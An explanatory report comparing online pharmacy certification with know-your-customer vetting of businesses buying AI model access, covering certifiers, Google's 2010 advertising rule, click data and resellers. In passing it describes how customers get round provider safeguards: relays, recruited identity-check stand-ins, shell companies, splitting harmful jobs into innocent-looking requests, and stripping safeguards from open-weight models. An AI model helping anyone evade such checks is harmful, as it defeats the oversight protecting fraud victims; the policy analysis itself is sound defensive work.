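# Vetting the Businesses That Buy Access to AI Models: Lessons from Online Pharmacy Certification

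## How online pharmacies and AI customers are checked

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell other businesses access to them through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the model over the internet and receives an answer. A company that sells access this way is an AI provider, and a business or person that builds a product or service on the model is a deployer. A bank's chatbot and a schoolchild's tutoring app may run on the same model but have different deployers.

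Access to AI models is also useful to fraudsters and hackers, so AI providers increasingly want to know who is buying it. Their main tool is "know your customer" (KYC), a practice from banking. The provider verifies a customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, who owns and controls it, before or during service. Certification, by contrast, is a third party's statement that a business meets a published standard.

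Online pharmacies have faced both kinds of check for about fifteen years. Google restricted pharmacy advertising to accredited sellers in 2010, and Visa tightened its rules for drug sellers in 2011. That experience is long enough to help AI providers predict how many bad customers such checks will stop, which harmless ones they will turn away, and how easily a front company or middleman can evade them.

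### Rogue pharmacies and what they need

A rogue pharmacy is an online drug seller that breaks the law or pharmacy standards of the country it sells into. Visa's *Online Pharmacy Guide for Acquirers* (2015), a manual for banks, lists four kinds of rogue conduct:

- selling prescription drugs without a valid prescription;
- selling drugs that the patient's country has not approved, including unlawful imports;
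- operating without a required pharmacy licence;
- fraud, or misleading statements about the drugs or the business.

Any one of them is enough. Visa also treats a website as an internet pharmacy if it only takes orders and passes them to someone else's warehouse, because the site facilitates the sale.

The patient's country sets the standard, so a licensed pharmacy that sells genuine drugs can be classed as rogue alongside sites that sell fakes. For example, a licensed pharmacy in Winnipeg might mail a genuine heart drug to a patient in Ohio. *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (Chesnes, Dai and Jin, 2014) notes that US law forbids such imports, although officials may let through a small parcel for personal use. Visa's manual repeats an estimate that 97% of internet pharmacy websites operate illegally, but this does not mean that 97% sell fakes.

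Any online drug seller, rogue or honest, needs customers and a way to take their money. A new pharmacy that nobody links to will rank low in a search engine's unpaid ("organic") results, so it buys sponsored links. To take card payments, it needs a merchant account at an acquiring bank, which is responsible to Visa or Mastercard for the seller's transactions. Search engines and acquiring banks are therefore gatekeepers, meaning firms that can refuse a service the seller needs. Few of them have staff who know the pharmacy laws of all fifty US states, let alone other countries, so they leave most of the work of checking pharmacies to certifiers.

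### The four certifiers

The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), a nonprofit that works for the US state boards of pharmacy, has accredited online pharmacies since 1999. NABP's *Eligibility Requirements and Standards* sets out ten standards for the entry level. A pharmacy must hold a licence where it is based and wherever its patients live. It may dispense only on a valid prescription, and it must register its web address under accurate, non-anonymous details. The broadest standard requires a pharmacy's affiliates to meet all the other standards. NABP counts as an affiliate any entity that has shared an owner or manager with the applicant in the past twelve months, any entity that uses the same phone number or street address, and any website that the applicant's site links to.

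NABP's *Digital Pharmacy* describes a higher level of approval, an accreditation that lasts three years. For this accreditation, NABP also reviews the pharmacy's written procedures and visits the premises on a date it announces beforehand, according to NABP's *Apply for Digital Pharmacy Accreditation*. A pharmacy with a single location pays about $12,400 over the three years, based on the price list in NABP's *Digital Pharmacy Accreditation*.

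LegitScript is a private company that helped Visa write its manual for banks. The nine standards in LegitScript's *Advertise Your Healthcare Services with Confidence* overlap heavily with NABP's. Both sets require licences where the business and its customers are located, valid prescriptions, and affiliates that follow the rules. Applicants must also disclose any criminal, regulatory or civil trouble from the past ten years and name every website they control, including those they do not want certified. LegitScript's *A Guide to Getting Started with Certification* lists what else to prepare, including business registrations and working login details for the patient portal. Applicants pay $975 per website to apply and $2,150 per website each year after that. LegitScript continues to monitor businesses after approving them.

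Chesnes and his co-authors call the remaining two certifiers "fundamentally different". They differ in which country's licence they accept. PharmacyChecker, an American company, accepts a pharmacy that is licensed in its own country, wherever it ships. Where PharmacyChecker considers the local regulator weak, as in India and Mauritius, it inspects the dispensing pharmacy every year, at $4,789 a visit according to its *International Pharmacy Verification Program*. The Canadian International Pharmacy Association (CIPA) is a trade association whose members sell to Americans from Canada and through partner pharmacies abroad. CIPA's *Standards and Policies* mentions more than 75 rules and an inspection of foreign dispensaries at least every two years. Its members must require a valid prescription, keep a health profile of each patient and have a licensed pharmacist on staff.

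So PharmacyChecker can consider a pharmacy exemplary and NABP can consider it illegitimate without either getting a fact wrong. But Levitt (2022), writing for PharmacyChecker in *What's the difference between the Canadian International Pharmacy Association (CIPA) and PharmacyChecker?*, argues that NABP and LegitScript wrongly label several safe foreign pharmacies "rogue". He blames the commercial interests of US pharmacies and funding from drug companies. His employer also has an interest here, since it competes with both organizations and has lost the most important recognition to them.

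Google decides which certifiers it recognizes, and its choices have changed. PharmacyChecker used to screen Google's pharmacy advertisers. In February 2010, Google switched to NABP for the United States and CIPA for Canada, as Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Google closes off online pharmacy advertising for non-certified sites* (2010) reported. Today Google's *Healthcare and medicines* policy lists only LegitScript and NABP for online pharmacies in both countries. Once certified, an advertiser must also apply to Google. Google's *Prescription drug services* policy requires the advertising account number and the certified web address, plus proof of the relationship if an agency applies on a pharmacy's behalf. In Britain, Google relies on the public register of the General Pharmaceutical Council, the pharmacy regulator, and does not require pharmacies to have private certification.

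Visa and Mastercard recognise the same two certifiers as Google. According to LegitScript, Visa announced in June 2017 that pharmacies taking card payments remotely needed certification from a recognised body. Mastercard has a similar rule, and NABP is on its list too.

A certifier's seal on a web page proves little, because anyone can copy an image. In August 2026, CIPA listed seventeen sites or site names that it does not certify in its *Important Notice*, and accused five of them of displaying its mark without permission. A gatekeeper has to look up the exact web address in the certifier's own directory.

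### From AI provider to end user

Most countries have no close equivalent of a pharmacy licence for AI deployers. To vet a deployer, an AI provider can draw on company registers, identity documents, the deployer's own account of its plans, and whatever it can observe once service begins. How much it can observe depends on how the deployer bought access.

On the shortest route, the deployer opens an account directly with the AI provider. The provider then holds the account name, the payment details and any documents it asked for. It also receives the text of every request, because the model runs on machines it controls, although a contract may limit what it keeps. The provider usually cannot identify the end users, the people typing into the deployer's product. Their requests arrive under the deployer's key, a code that identifies the account, so requests from a thousand end users look much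 like those from one busy customer.

(The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, draws the lines differently: its "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than private purposes, so a shop that merely switches on a finished chatbot counts. A business that builds a model into a system of its own is a "downstream provider" under the Act, where everyday usage calls it a deployer.)

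Many businesses buy through a cloud marketplace instead. On Amazon Bedrock, customers use models from several AI providers through an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud company. According to AWS documentation quoted in an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, AWS copies each provider's model into accounts that only AWS operates, so the provider has no access to the logs, the prompts or the model's answers. This is a large part of the appeal for businesses with confidential data, but it also prevents AI providers from seeing how people use their models there.

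*Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reported that in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use Anthropic's new model only if they let AWS pass their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety, to catch novel attacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. Some customers were unhappy. One German practitioner called the requirement a deal breaker, and a commenter with health data asked whether sharing it would even be legal.

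The arrangement has since changed. AWS's *Data retention* page now describes the sharing option as a legacy setting that shares nothing. Customers of the Claude Fable models must instead allow AWS to keep their traffic for up to 30 days and review it, and none of it goes to Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore require monitoring, but AWS carries it out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page adds that human review applies to traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, and that certain eligible customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. If AWS suspects abuse, it can email questions to the account holder and suspend the account if they don't answer.

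A reseller buys access from an AI provider and sells it on, with or without permission. If the reseller buys directly, the provider knows its account and can read the requests, but cannot tell which of the reseller's customers wrote them. Some unauthorised resellers run a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests through accounts in other names, so the account name is misleading too.

Google has the same problem in pharmacy advertising. It deals directly with everyone who advertises through Google Ads, but it also sells space to "authorized buyers", firms that bid in automated auctions on behalf of their own advertisers. An earlier version of its policy barred those firms from running online pharmacy ads because, Google said, "we lack insight to the identity of those advertisers." Google lifted the bar in January 2026, though it still has no direct relationship with those advertisers.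 Its *Pharmaceutical products and services policy* now lets authorized buyers advertise prescription drug services in permitted countries, within local law, without certification from Google. PPC Land's *Google gives programmatic buyers new freedom on prescription drug ads* points out that an advertiser can now reach similar ad space through these buyers, with fewer checks.

### Five things a check can establish

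When a gatekeeper reports that it has "verified" a customer, it may have established any of five things.

1. **A person is real.** Somebody of that name exists and is the one applying. An identity document matched to a live photograph is the usual evidence.
2. **A company exists.** It appears in an official register and has an address and a phone that somebody answers.
3. **Who owns it.** The beneficial owner is the person who in the end owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the papers. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can be perfectly genuine as a register entry and still hide this person.
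4. **What it says it will do.** The customer describes a business, and the description is plausible and within the rules.
5. **What it then does.**

KYC in the narrow sense checks people, companies and owners. Pharmacy certification also checks the stated business, by comparing licences and prescription procedures with a published standard, and makes a limited attempt to check conduct. NABP's inspectors arrive on a day the pharmacy knows in advance. Mastercard has required a scan of every new merchant's website before the first transaction, and persistent monitoring afterwards, since January 2026, according to LegitScript's *Navigating Changes to Mastercard’s Merchant Monitoring Program (MMP)* (2025), but a website scan cannot show what the merchant ships. Visa's manual has a chapter on sellers who make their websites look legitimate, for instance by stating a prescription requirement that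 they do not enforce.

Visa's manual mentions licensed Canadian internet pharmacies with ties to the sale of counterfeit cancer medicines that contained no active ingredient. If a seller like this applied to a bank, the bank could confirm that the pharmacist is real, the company is registered, the form names the true owner, and the website accurately describes a mail-order pharmacy that fills prescriptions. None of these checks would show that the medicine is fake. Even the owner may not know, if a wholesaler supplied it. Someone would have to test the drug or trace where it came from to find out.

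In an invented example, the deployer is a small software firm that applies for API access to build a tool that drafts letters from letting agents to their tenants. The founder's passport is genuine, the firm exists, the founder owns all of it, and the tool works as described. Three months later, the founder uses the same API account to write messages asking the same tenants to pay their rent into a new bank account that belongs to the founder.

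The AI provider is better placed to detect fraud than the pharmacy's bank was. The bank never handles the drugs, whereas the provider's own model writes the fraudulent letters, and the provider can read them if the customer has a direct account. If the customer uses Bedrock, only AWS could read them. If the customer goes through a reseller, the provider might see the letters without knowing whose they were. Reading them may not be enough to identify fraud, because an honest letting agent that has changed banks would send its tenants almost the same letter.

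## Four positions on vetting customers, and the argument from pharmacies to AI

People disagree about where a gatekeeper that cannot catch every bad customer should put its effort. Some want careful checks before a customer gets access. Others expect checks to achieve little, because determined customers find another way in while honest ones do the paperwork. A third group would put less effort into screening and more into pursuing bad customers once their misconduct is known. A fourth group worries most about the harmless people whom checks turn away.

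### Checking customers at the door

NABP and LegitScript check pharmacies in advance. The argument for this is that a patient cannot tell from a website whether the pills are genuine, and may find out only when the treatment fails, so someone who knows the law should examine the pharmacy before its first sale. The rules on affiliates also make it harder for the owner of a disgraced site to get a new one approved.

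Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar check for computing power, or "compute". Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Under the proposal, US law would require a cloud company to identify any customer whose project exceeded a set amount of compute. The company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of the directors, and the birth date, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. It would check these details against government registers. It would also ask what the compute was for, watch for use that did not match the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government.

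Egan and Heim chose cloud companies because they can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They also expected the burden to be light, because only a handful of projects in 2023 were large enough to reach their suggested threshold. That threshold was near the compute used for GPT-4, an OpenAI model that cost an estimated $50 million to train.

They expected some customers to evade the rules by splitting a big project into pieces below the threshold, spreading orders over several cloud companies, or hiding behind shell companies. The proposed remedies include information sharing between cloud companies, government spot checks, and fines. The case for fines comes from banking. From 1972, a US law required banks to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce it and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty,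 and reporting rose sharply.

The proposal covers training but not inference, the everyday use of a finished model. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider role for cloud companies as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, and compared them to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) thinks the argument applies to inference in principle but is harder to put into practice, because training customers are few, large and easy to identify, while API requests are small, numerous and often generated by other software. The light burden that Egan and Heim promised depended on checking very few customers, so an AI provider that vetted everyone could not promise the same.

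Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, outlines an access review for API customers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). A customer would state what it wants the model for, and the AI provider would compare this with a policy on acceptable uses. The provider would then look into who the customer is, using government identity documents, terrorist lists and press reports of crime. It could ask riskier companies for a full list of beneficial owners. It could also read the customer's past requests.

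Most customers would never face these I.D. checks. In one version, anyone can use the model, and the permission check applies only when a request requires a dangerous ability. In another, the public gets a model without that ability and vetted customers get the full one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the same idea to hacking skills. Established cybersecurity companies would get the strongest tools first, and in some cases would keep them only until they finished a specific job, such as finding and fixing the flaws in one piece of software.

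### Moving the problem elsewhere

Tom Uren, a security analyst formerly at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that checks can hold back a market with enough money in it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) discusses the resellers who supply Chinese customers with American models that the AI providers do not offer in China. When a fake identity document fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. The AI provider then verifies a real person with a genuine document, but that person is not the actual customer. Uren expects the resellers to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. He writes that temporary US export controls on two Anthropic models probably would have stopped the resellers, but only by stopping nearly everyone else too.

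Banks have been checking customers for much longer, and critics say the results are poor. The researcher Ronald Pol estimates that anti-money-laundering rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. The rules cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Egan and Heim cite a similar cost of $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also find the system expensive and apparently "far from effective", though they want to improve it rather than scrap it.

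I would not lean hard on the 0.1%.

Pol himself warns in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data are poorly validated. Seizures are also an odd measure of a rule that is partly meant to deter, because a launderer whom the bank turned away leaves nothing to seize. A finding by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards for these rules, is harder to dismiss. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the task force studied many countries and found that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity.

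Still, not everyone moves to another channel when one closes. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of VDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, VDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid through regulated channels were unlikely to follow. These subscribers probably had less at stake than professional criminals, but a gatekeeper still achieves something if only the professionals get around it.

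### Pursuing sellers after they get in

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied which part of a rogue seller's business is hardest to replace by following the banking arrangements of 40 networks that sold counterfeit drugs and software. A seller can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but one that loses its merchant account may need weeks to find a new bank, and few banks will take such sellers. It may also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. In earlier work, members of the same team found that three banks served the sites behind more than 95% of the spam emails in their study.

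This suggests that gatekeepers could spend their time investigating suspicious sites instead of guessing which applicants will turn out to be crooks. An investigator buys something from a site, sees which bank takes the payment, and complains to the card network. McCoy and colleagues found that such complaints devastated counterfeit software sales but hurt pharmacies less.

Account closures can hurt sellers even when they keep regaining access. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), a study of services like VDOS, describes an operator complaining on a forum that PayPal had limited five of his accounts. The owners of another service blamed its collapse on repeated PayPal closures, saying they had to pay for servers themselves. That may have been an excuse, but it is consistent with *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which reviews research on cybercrime and concludes that accounts,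 web traffic and infrastructure are cheap and plentiful, while ways of turning a crime into cash are scarce and slow to replace.

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to go after AI resellers. Many resellers advertise openly and take payment through ordinary Chinese apps, so they are not hard to find, but those based in China are harder for the US government to reach. Uren, who has doubts about checks, also thinks action against named companies is more promising, but he expects the US government to avoid it because it fears damaging relations with China.

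### Shutting out harmless customers

PharmacyChecker complains that the American certifiers treat safe foreign pharmacies like dangerous ones. Closing off a safe foreign pharmacy may leave patients who cannot afford a drug at home without it. Certifiers who judged their vetting only by the rogue sellers it stopped would count blocking the safe pharmacy as a success.

Some AI users are in a similar position to this patient. The customers of China's resellers include professors, students and hobbyists, according to Uren, and the AI providers' rules exclude them because of where they live. A bank can easily meet a demand for company papers, but the same demand may prevent a student with an idea from getting access. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests does so far more than monitoring a training run. Shah and colleagues, who favour access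 reviews, accept that KYC adds friction for users.

Some critics oppose controlled access altogether. The investor Bill Gurley has argued that treating open AI models as a danger to be licensed and contained violates the free-market principles behind American innovation, according to an August 2026 report in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. His argument is about control of the models themselves, but anyone who accepts it will probably dislike passport checks too.

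Egan and Heim concede part of this case. They write that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to countries with looser rules. Wrongful exclusion can therefore also be displacement, because when a harmless customer leaves, the gatekeeper can no longer see what that customer does.

### The argument from analogy

The case for copying pharmacy certification in AI runs roughly as follows:

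1. Certification cut rogue pharmacies' access to customers and payments.
2. It did so by raising the cost of re-entry, so that a barred seller could not simply return under a new name.
3. Access to AI models has a comparable bottleneck.
4. Therefore, vetting customers will keep bad ones out of AI too.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because a refused applicant can try again. Suppose a check stops nine bad applicants in ten, and each attempt is independent of the last. A bad applicant who tries once has a 10% chance of getting in, but one who can try twenty times has an 88% chance. Making each attempt expensive may therefore do more good than making the check a little stricter.

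But the evidence that re-entry is costly comes mainly from merchant accounts that banks closed after complaints. McCoy and colleagues published it in 2012, five years before Visa announced its certification requirement. It supports pursuing violators at least as much as it supports checking customers before they get access, so it does not by itself make the case for certification.

The third premise is partly right. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, much as only a few banks would serve rogue pharmacies. But an account with one of those companies is much easier to replace than a merchant account, and in that respect it seems closer to a web address. Anthropic says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks in 2026.

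The effect of closing an account also depends on what the business uses it for. All of a rogue pharmacy's card sales pass through its merchant account, so closing the account stops that income. For many fraudsters, an AI model is only a tool. If the founder of the letting-agent firm lost API access, he could still write to the tenants himself and collect their rent. Losing the bank account would hurt him much more. A reseller is closer to the pharmacy, since access to the model is what it sells.

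### What the gatekeeper can see

An AI provider can watch what a direct customer does, which a certifier mostly cannot. Shah and colleagues describe software that could compare a request with the customer's earlier ones, with other customers' requests, and with background information about the customer. The provider can therefore accept a customer on little evidence and reverse that decision later. Identity checks then also serve to stop a banned customer from opening another account.

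Customers can get around this too, by breaking a harmful job into many requests that each look innocent or by spreading the requests over several accounts. Ansari rated twenty methods of overseeing the use of models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. However, that result assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state acting as the deployer.

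On balance this difference helps AI providers, but it strengthens the case for pursuit more than the case for strict entry checks. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for cloud companies that would see how much compute a customer used but not what the customer ran. Such companies have to rely heavily on what they learn at the start.

### How much harm one customer can do

The harm a rogue pharmacy does grows with its sales. If 100 rogue pharmacies of equal size apply and a check refuses 90 of them, the harm falls by about 90%, which is a very good result.

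Now suppose that 100 people want a model's help with an attack that could kill thousands, and that the same check refuses 90 of them. If each person admitted has a 1% chance of succeeding, the check cuts the chance of at least one attack from 63% to 10%. If each has a 20% chance, it cuts it only from near certainty to 89%. These numbers are invented, and a real check would probably reduce the risk by less, because the people who got through would tend to be the more skilful ones.

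Pursuit also works badly here, because it begins only after somebody has done something. Shah and colleagues argue that a developer cannot wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. This is a good argument for strict checks on access to the few abilities that could cause a disaster, but a much weaker one for vetting every customer, because the harm from ordinary fraud grows with the number of victims, as it does with the pharmacies.

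### Models that anyone can download

A rogue pharmacy that lost its merchant account could not download a replacement, but someone whom an AI provider refuses can download an open-weight model, a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to run. No provider reads the requests to a downloaded model, and users can remove many of its built-in safeguards with a little more training.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes their performance as "near-frontier" and finds that they are already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. Users don't need their own chips to use these models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American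 chips and cloud services help them spread. A cloud company that hosts one could check its customers, but the threshold that Egan and Heim proposed is far too high to cover someone who only uses a finished model.

How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on the task. A model from last year can write a convincing letter about a new bank account, so refusing a fraudster the newest model may achieve almost nothing. A delay of a few months may matter a great deal when the task is finding unknown flaws in software. If defenders get the best model first, they can use that time to repair flaws an attacker would otherwise find.

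The delay may depend partly on vetting. Some developers use distillation, training one model on the answers of a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If AI providers could keep these customers out, the open-weight models might fall further behind. Nothing like this happened with pharmacies, because a rogue seller could not use its merchant account to build a competing card network. But keeping these customers out would require AI providers to stop well-funded companies with thousands of accounts, and Uren expects them to fail at that.

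### Gatekeepers that are also sellers

Search engines and banks also earn money from the customers they admit, so this difference is one of degree. But Google and the card networks rely on outside certifiers. A card network can also fine a bank that serves an illegal pharmacy, and the bank has to cover refunds if the pharmacy disappears. An AI provider that vets its own customers keeps the revenue from those it approves, and most of the harm from a customer's scam falls on strangers.

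Sellers are most tempted not to investigate a customer when it is large and its papers are in order. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out in 2026 that a restricted Chinese company can legally get access to American models through a subsidiary in Singapore. Where the law allows the sale, only the seller can decide to investigate who is behind the subsidiary, and it might lose the sale by doing so.

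AI providers do have selfish reasons to refuse some customers. A company that distils a provider's model may become its competitor, whereas a scammer who pays on time threatens the provider with little more than bad publicity. Providers will therefore probably watch more closely for copying than for fraud, unless they are fined for their customers' fraud. The Bank of Boston's experience suggests that a fine need not be enormous to make an industry take a problem seriously.

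### Six questions that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, which the next six sections take in turn.

1. Did certification keep rogue pharmacies out of search advertising? This was a fairly pure trial of checking at the door.
2. Did card network rules cut off rogue pharmacies' payments? If closing accounts worked better than certifying sellers, AI providers should spend more on pursuit.
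3. What do AI providers check, and does passing predict good conduct? A check that honest and dishonest customers pass equally often is only paperwork.
4. Can identity checks see through shell companies? If not, a banned customer needs little more than a new company name.
5. Do resellers undo the checks? Uren thinks they largely do, while Dagher, Xiao and Feldman think the US government can fight back.
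6. Whom do the checks wrongly keep out? Even a check that stops many rogues may not be worth having if it turns away enough harmless people.

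## Did certification keep rogue pharmacies out of search advertising?

Certification mostly kept rogue pharmacies out of search advertising. After the big search engines changed their rules in 2010, clicks on ads for pharmacies without the approved certificate fell by about 99% on American search pages. But the rules did not cover unpaid results, and many customers clicked on those instead, so total search traffic to the barred sites fell by only about half. Rogue sellers could also reach patients in other ways, including through hacked websites and social media.

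### Screening before 2010

Google was already screening pharmacies before 2010. *Response of Eric Schmidt, Executive Chairman, Google Inc* (2011), a set of written answers to the US Senate, describes the earlier checks. At first, a company called SquareTrade confirmed that a pharmacy was licensed in Canada or at least one US state, and had the pharmacy promise to follow US law. PharmacyChecker later took over and approved Canadian pharmacies that shipped ordinary prescription drugs to Americans, but not pharmacies that shipped controlled drugs, which carry a risk of abuse.

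Some advertisers that neither company would approve still ran ads on Google. Some did this by setting up a campaign aimed at another country, where Google did not ask for a certificate, and later switching the audience to the United States. Google did not check again when the campaign changed. Others left pharmaceutical terms out of their ads, because Google relied on that wording to decide which advertisers its staff would review.

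According to Chesnes and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed in July 2009 that pharmacies without PharmacyChecker's approval were advertising on Google. A month later, LegitScript and a partner reported that 89.7% of the pharmacy advertisers they examined on Microsoft's Bing were rogue. LegitScript stood to gain from that finding, since Google hired it in April 2010 to help enforce a stricter rule.

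### The new rule and the $500 million forfeiture

By then federal prosecutors were investigating Google. The case began with a man who had fled to Mexico during a fraud investigation and used Google's ads to sell drugs illegally. After his capture, he explained to investigators how he had done it. They then set up undercover websites to advertise illegal drug sales through Google.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales* (2011), Google had known since 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to American patients was generally illegal. Google blocked ads from pharmacies in other foreign countries but continued to allow them from Canadian ones. From 2003 through 2009, its customer support also helped some Canadian pharmacies place and improve their ads and make their websites more effective. Google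 knew that many of these pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation instead of requiring a valid prescription, and that many charged extra for doing so.

NABP wrote to Google in 2003 and 2008 to warn that such imports were illegal. Google changed its policy only after it learned of the criminal investigation at the end of May 2009. On February 9, 2010, it announced that pharmacies advertising to Americans would need NABP's certificate. Microsoft and Yahoo adopted the same requirement on June 10.

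In August 2011, Google agreed to forfeit $500 million. Two lawyers, Koustas and Fleder, noted in *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising; What is Next?* (2011) that the sum was far more than Google had earned from the ads, because it also included what the pharmacies had earned from American customers. They assumed that Google paid to avoid a prosecution that would have cost it even more. Google conceded that it should not have allowed the ads, according to *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011). Schmidt said that Google had punished nobody for accepting the certified Canadian pharmacies, because that had been a company decision. He said it had, however, disciplined or dismissed several employees who broke its advertising policies.

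The new rule was much easier to apply than the old one. Fewer than 20 online pharmacies in the country held NABP's certificate in 2011, so Google could refuse every pharmacy not on that short list. Google also paid an outside company to search regularly for drug ads that its filters had missed.

Some barred sellers kept advertising by presenting themselves as supplement shops, so the harder task became identifying which advertisers were pharmacies. An AI provider that asked for extra evidence only from customers working in biology would have a similar problem, because a customer with something to hide could claim to work in another field.

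### Clicks before and after

Chesnes and colleagues measured the effect of the rule with data from comScore, which tracks the online activity of about a million American households and scales the results up to the whole country. They narrowed more than 8,000 search terms to 528 that accounted for most of the relevant traffic. For each term, they had monthly counts of paid and unpaid clicks on five search engines from September 2008 to September 2012.

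They sorted pharmacies into three tiers by certificate. Pharmacies approved by NABP or LegitScript could advertise both before and after Google changed its rule in 2010. Pharmacies approved only by PharmacyChecker or CIPA, which I will call "foreign-certified", could advertise until the change. Uncertified pharmacies had no approval from any of the four certifiers. Google had barred them before 2010 too, but its screening missed some.

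The sample contained 25 foreign-certified and 135 uncertified sites. These are the average monthly clicks per site:

| | Before the rule (Sept 2008 to Jan 2010) | After the rule (March 2010 to July 2011) | After the forfeiture (Sept 2011 to Sept 2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-certified, paid | 6,531 | 639 | 2 |
| Foreign-certified, unpaid | 1,823 | 5,642 | 4,824 |
| Uncertified, paid | 697 | 52 | 22 |
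| Uncertified, unpaid | 670 | 880 | 497 |

Multiplying these averages by the number of sites gives about 257,000 paid clicks a month before the rule and 3,000 in the last period, which is the 99% fall. Paid clicks approached zero only in September 2010, seven months after Google's announcement. Among the uncertified sites, 28 had enough paid clicks for comScore to measure in the first period, 13 in the second and one in the third.

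Certification worked well as a way of keeping sellers out of advertising. However, nearly two-thirds of the lost paid clicks had gone to foreign-certified pharmacies. Google had previously accepted these pharmacies, and their drugs proved genuine in one set of test purchases.

All search traffic to the two groups, paid and unpaid together, fell from about 393,000 clicks a month to 191,000.

### Estimating what would have happened without the rule

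A before-and-after comparison can mislead, because people's interest in buying drugs online might have changed anyway. So the researchers estimated how many unpaid clicks each pharmacy would have received without the rule. They used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison for each pharmacy out of websites that the rule did not affect:

1. Take one pharmacy, and find health websites that do not sell drugs, such as WebMD, whose unpaid clicks before the rule were similar. The researchers kept the 80 closest.
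2. Give each of these websites a weight, so that the weighted average of their clicks follows the pharmacy's clicks as closely as possible before the rule. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.
3. Keep the weights fixed, and calculate the same weighted average for the months after the rule.
4. Subtract this average from the clicks that the pharmacy really received. The difference is the estimated effect.

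The effect on a pharmacy in a given month is *y* − (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where *y* is the pharmacy's clicks, each *x* is the clicks on one comparison website, and each *w* is that website's weight.

Suppose a pharmacy got 1,000 unpaid clicks a month before the rule, while one health website got 500 and another got 2,000. Giving the first website a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third produces an average of 1,000, which matches the pharmacy. If the two websites later get 600 and 2,100 clicks, the weighted average is 1,100. If the pharmacy then gets 3,100, the estimated effect of the rule is a gain of 2,000 clicks.

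To check whether a gain might be due to chance, the researchers pretended that the rule had applied to each of 5,000 random sets of health websites and calculated each set's average "gain". Foreign-certified pharmacies gained an average of 5,779 unpaid clicks a month in the period after the rule, and only about 1% of the random sets gained as much. The estimated gain after the forfeiture was 5,561, which is a little less certain because about 7% of the random sets matched it.

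The method would fail if the rule also changed traffic to the comparison websites. WebMD, for example, might have picked up some of the clicks that pharmacy ads used to get. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

### How much of the lost traffic came back

The 25 foreign-certified pharmacies cannot all have gained 5,779 unpaid clicks, because they averaged only 5,642 in that period. A gain that large would have replaced 88% of the 6,531 paid clicks that the average foreign-certified pharmacy had been getting.

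The estimate probably covers only the 17 of the 25 sites that had measurable unpaid clicks before the rule. Across all 25, the raw increase in unpaid clicks was 3,819 per site. If nearly all of that increase went to the 17, they gained about 5,600 each, which is close to the estimate. Across all 25 sites, new unpaid clicks replaced about 65% of the lost paid clicks in the first period after the rule and 46% in the second.

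The median gain was much smaller, at 954 clicks and then 1,553. A few sites with large gains pull the mean up. One of them, canadapharmacyonline.com, started with no more than 400 unpaid clicks a month and then surged. The median pharmacy also had only 2,105 paid clicks a month before the rule, far below the mean, so it had fewer clicks to lose and regain.

Relative to its size, the typical pharmacy did about as well as the group as a whole. The median gain after the rule equalled 44% of a pharmacy's earlier total clicks. Paid clicks had made up about 66% of that total on average, so a typical pharmacy got back roughly two-thirds of the clicks it lost.

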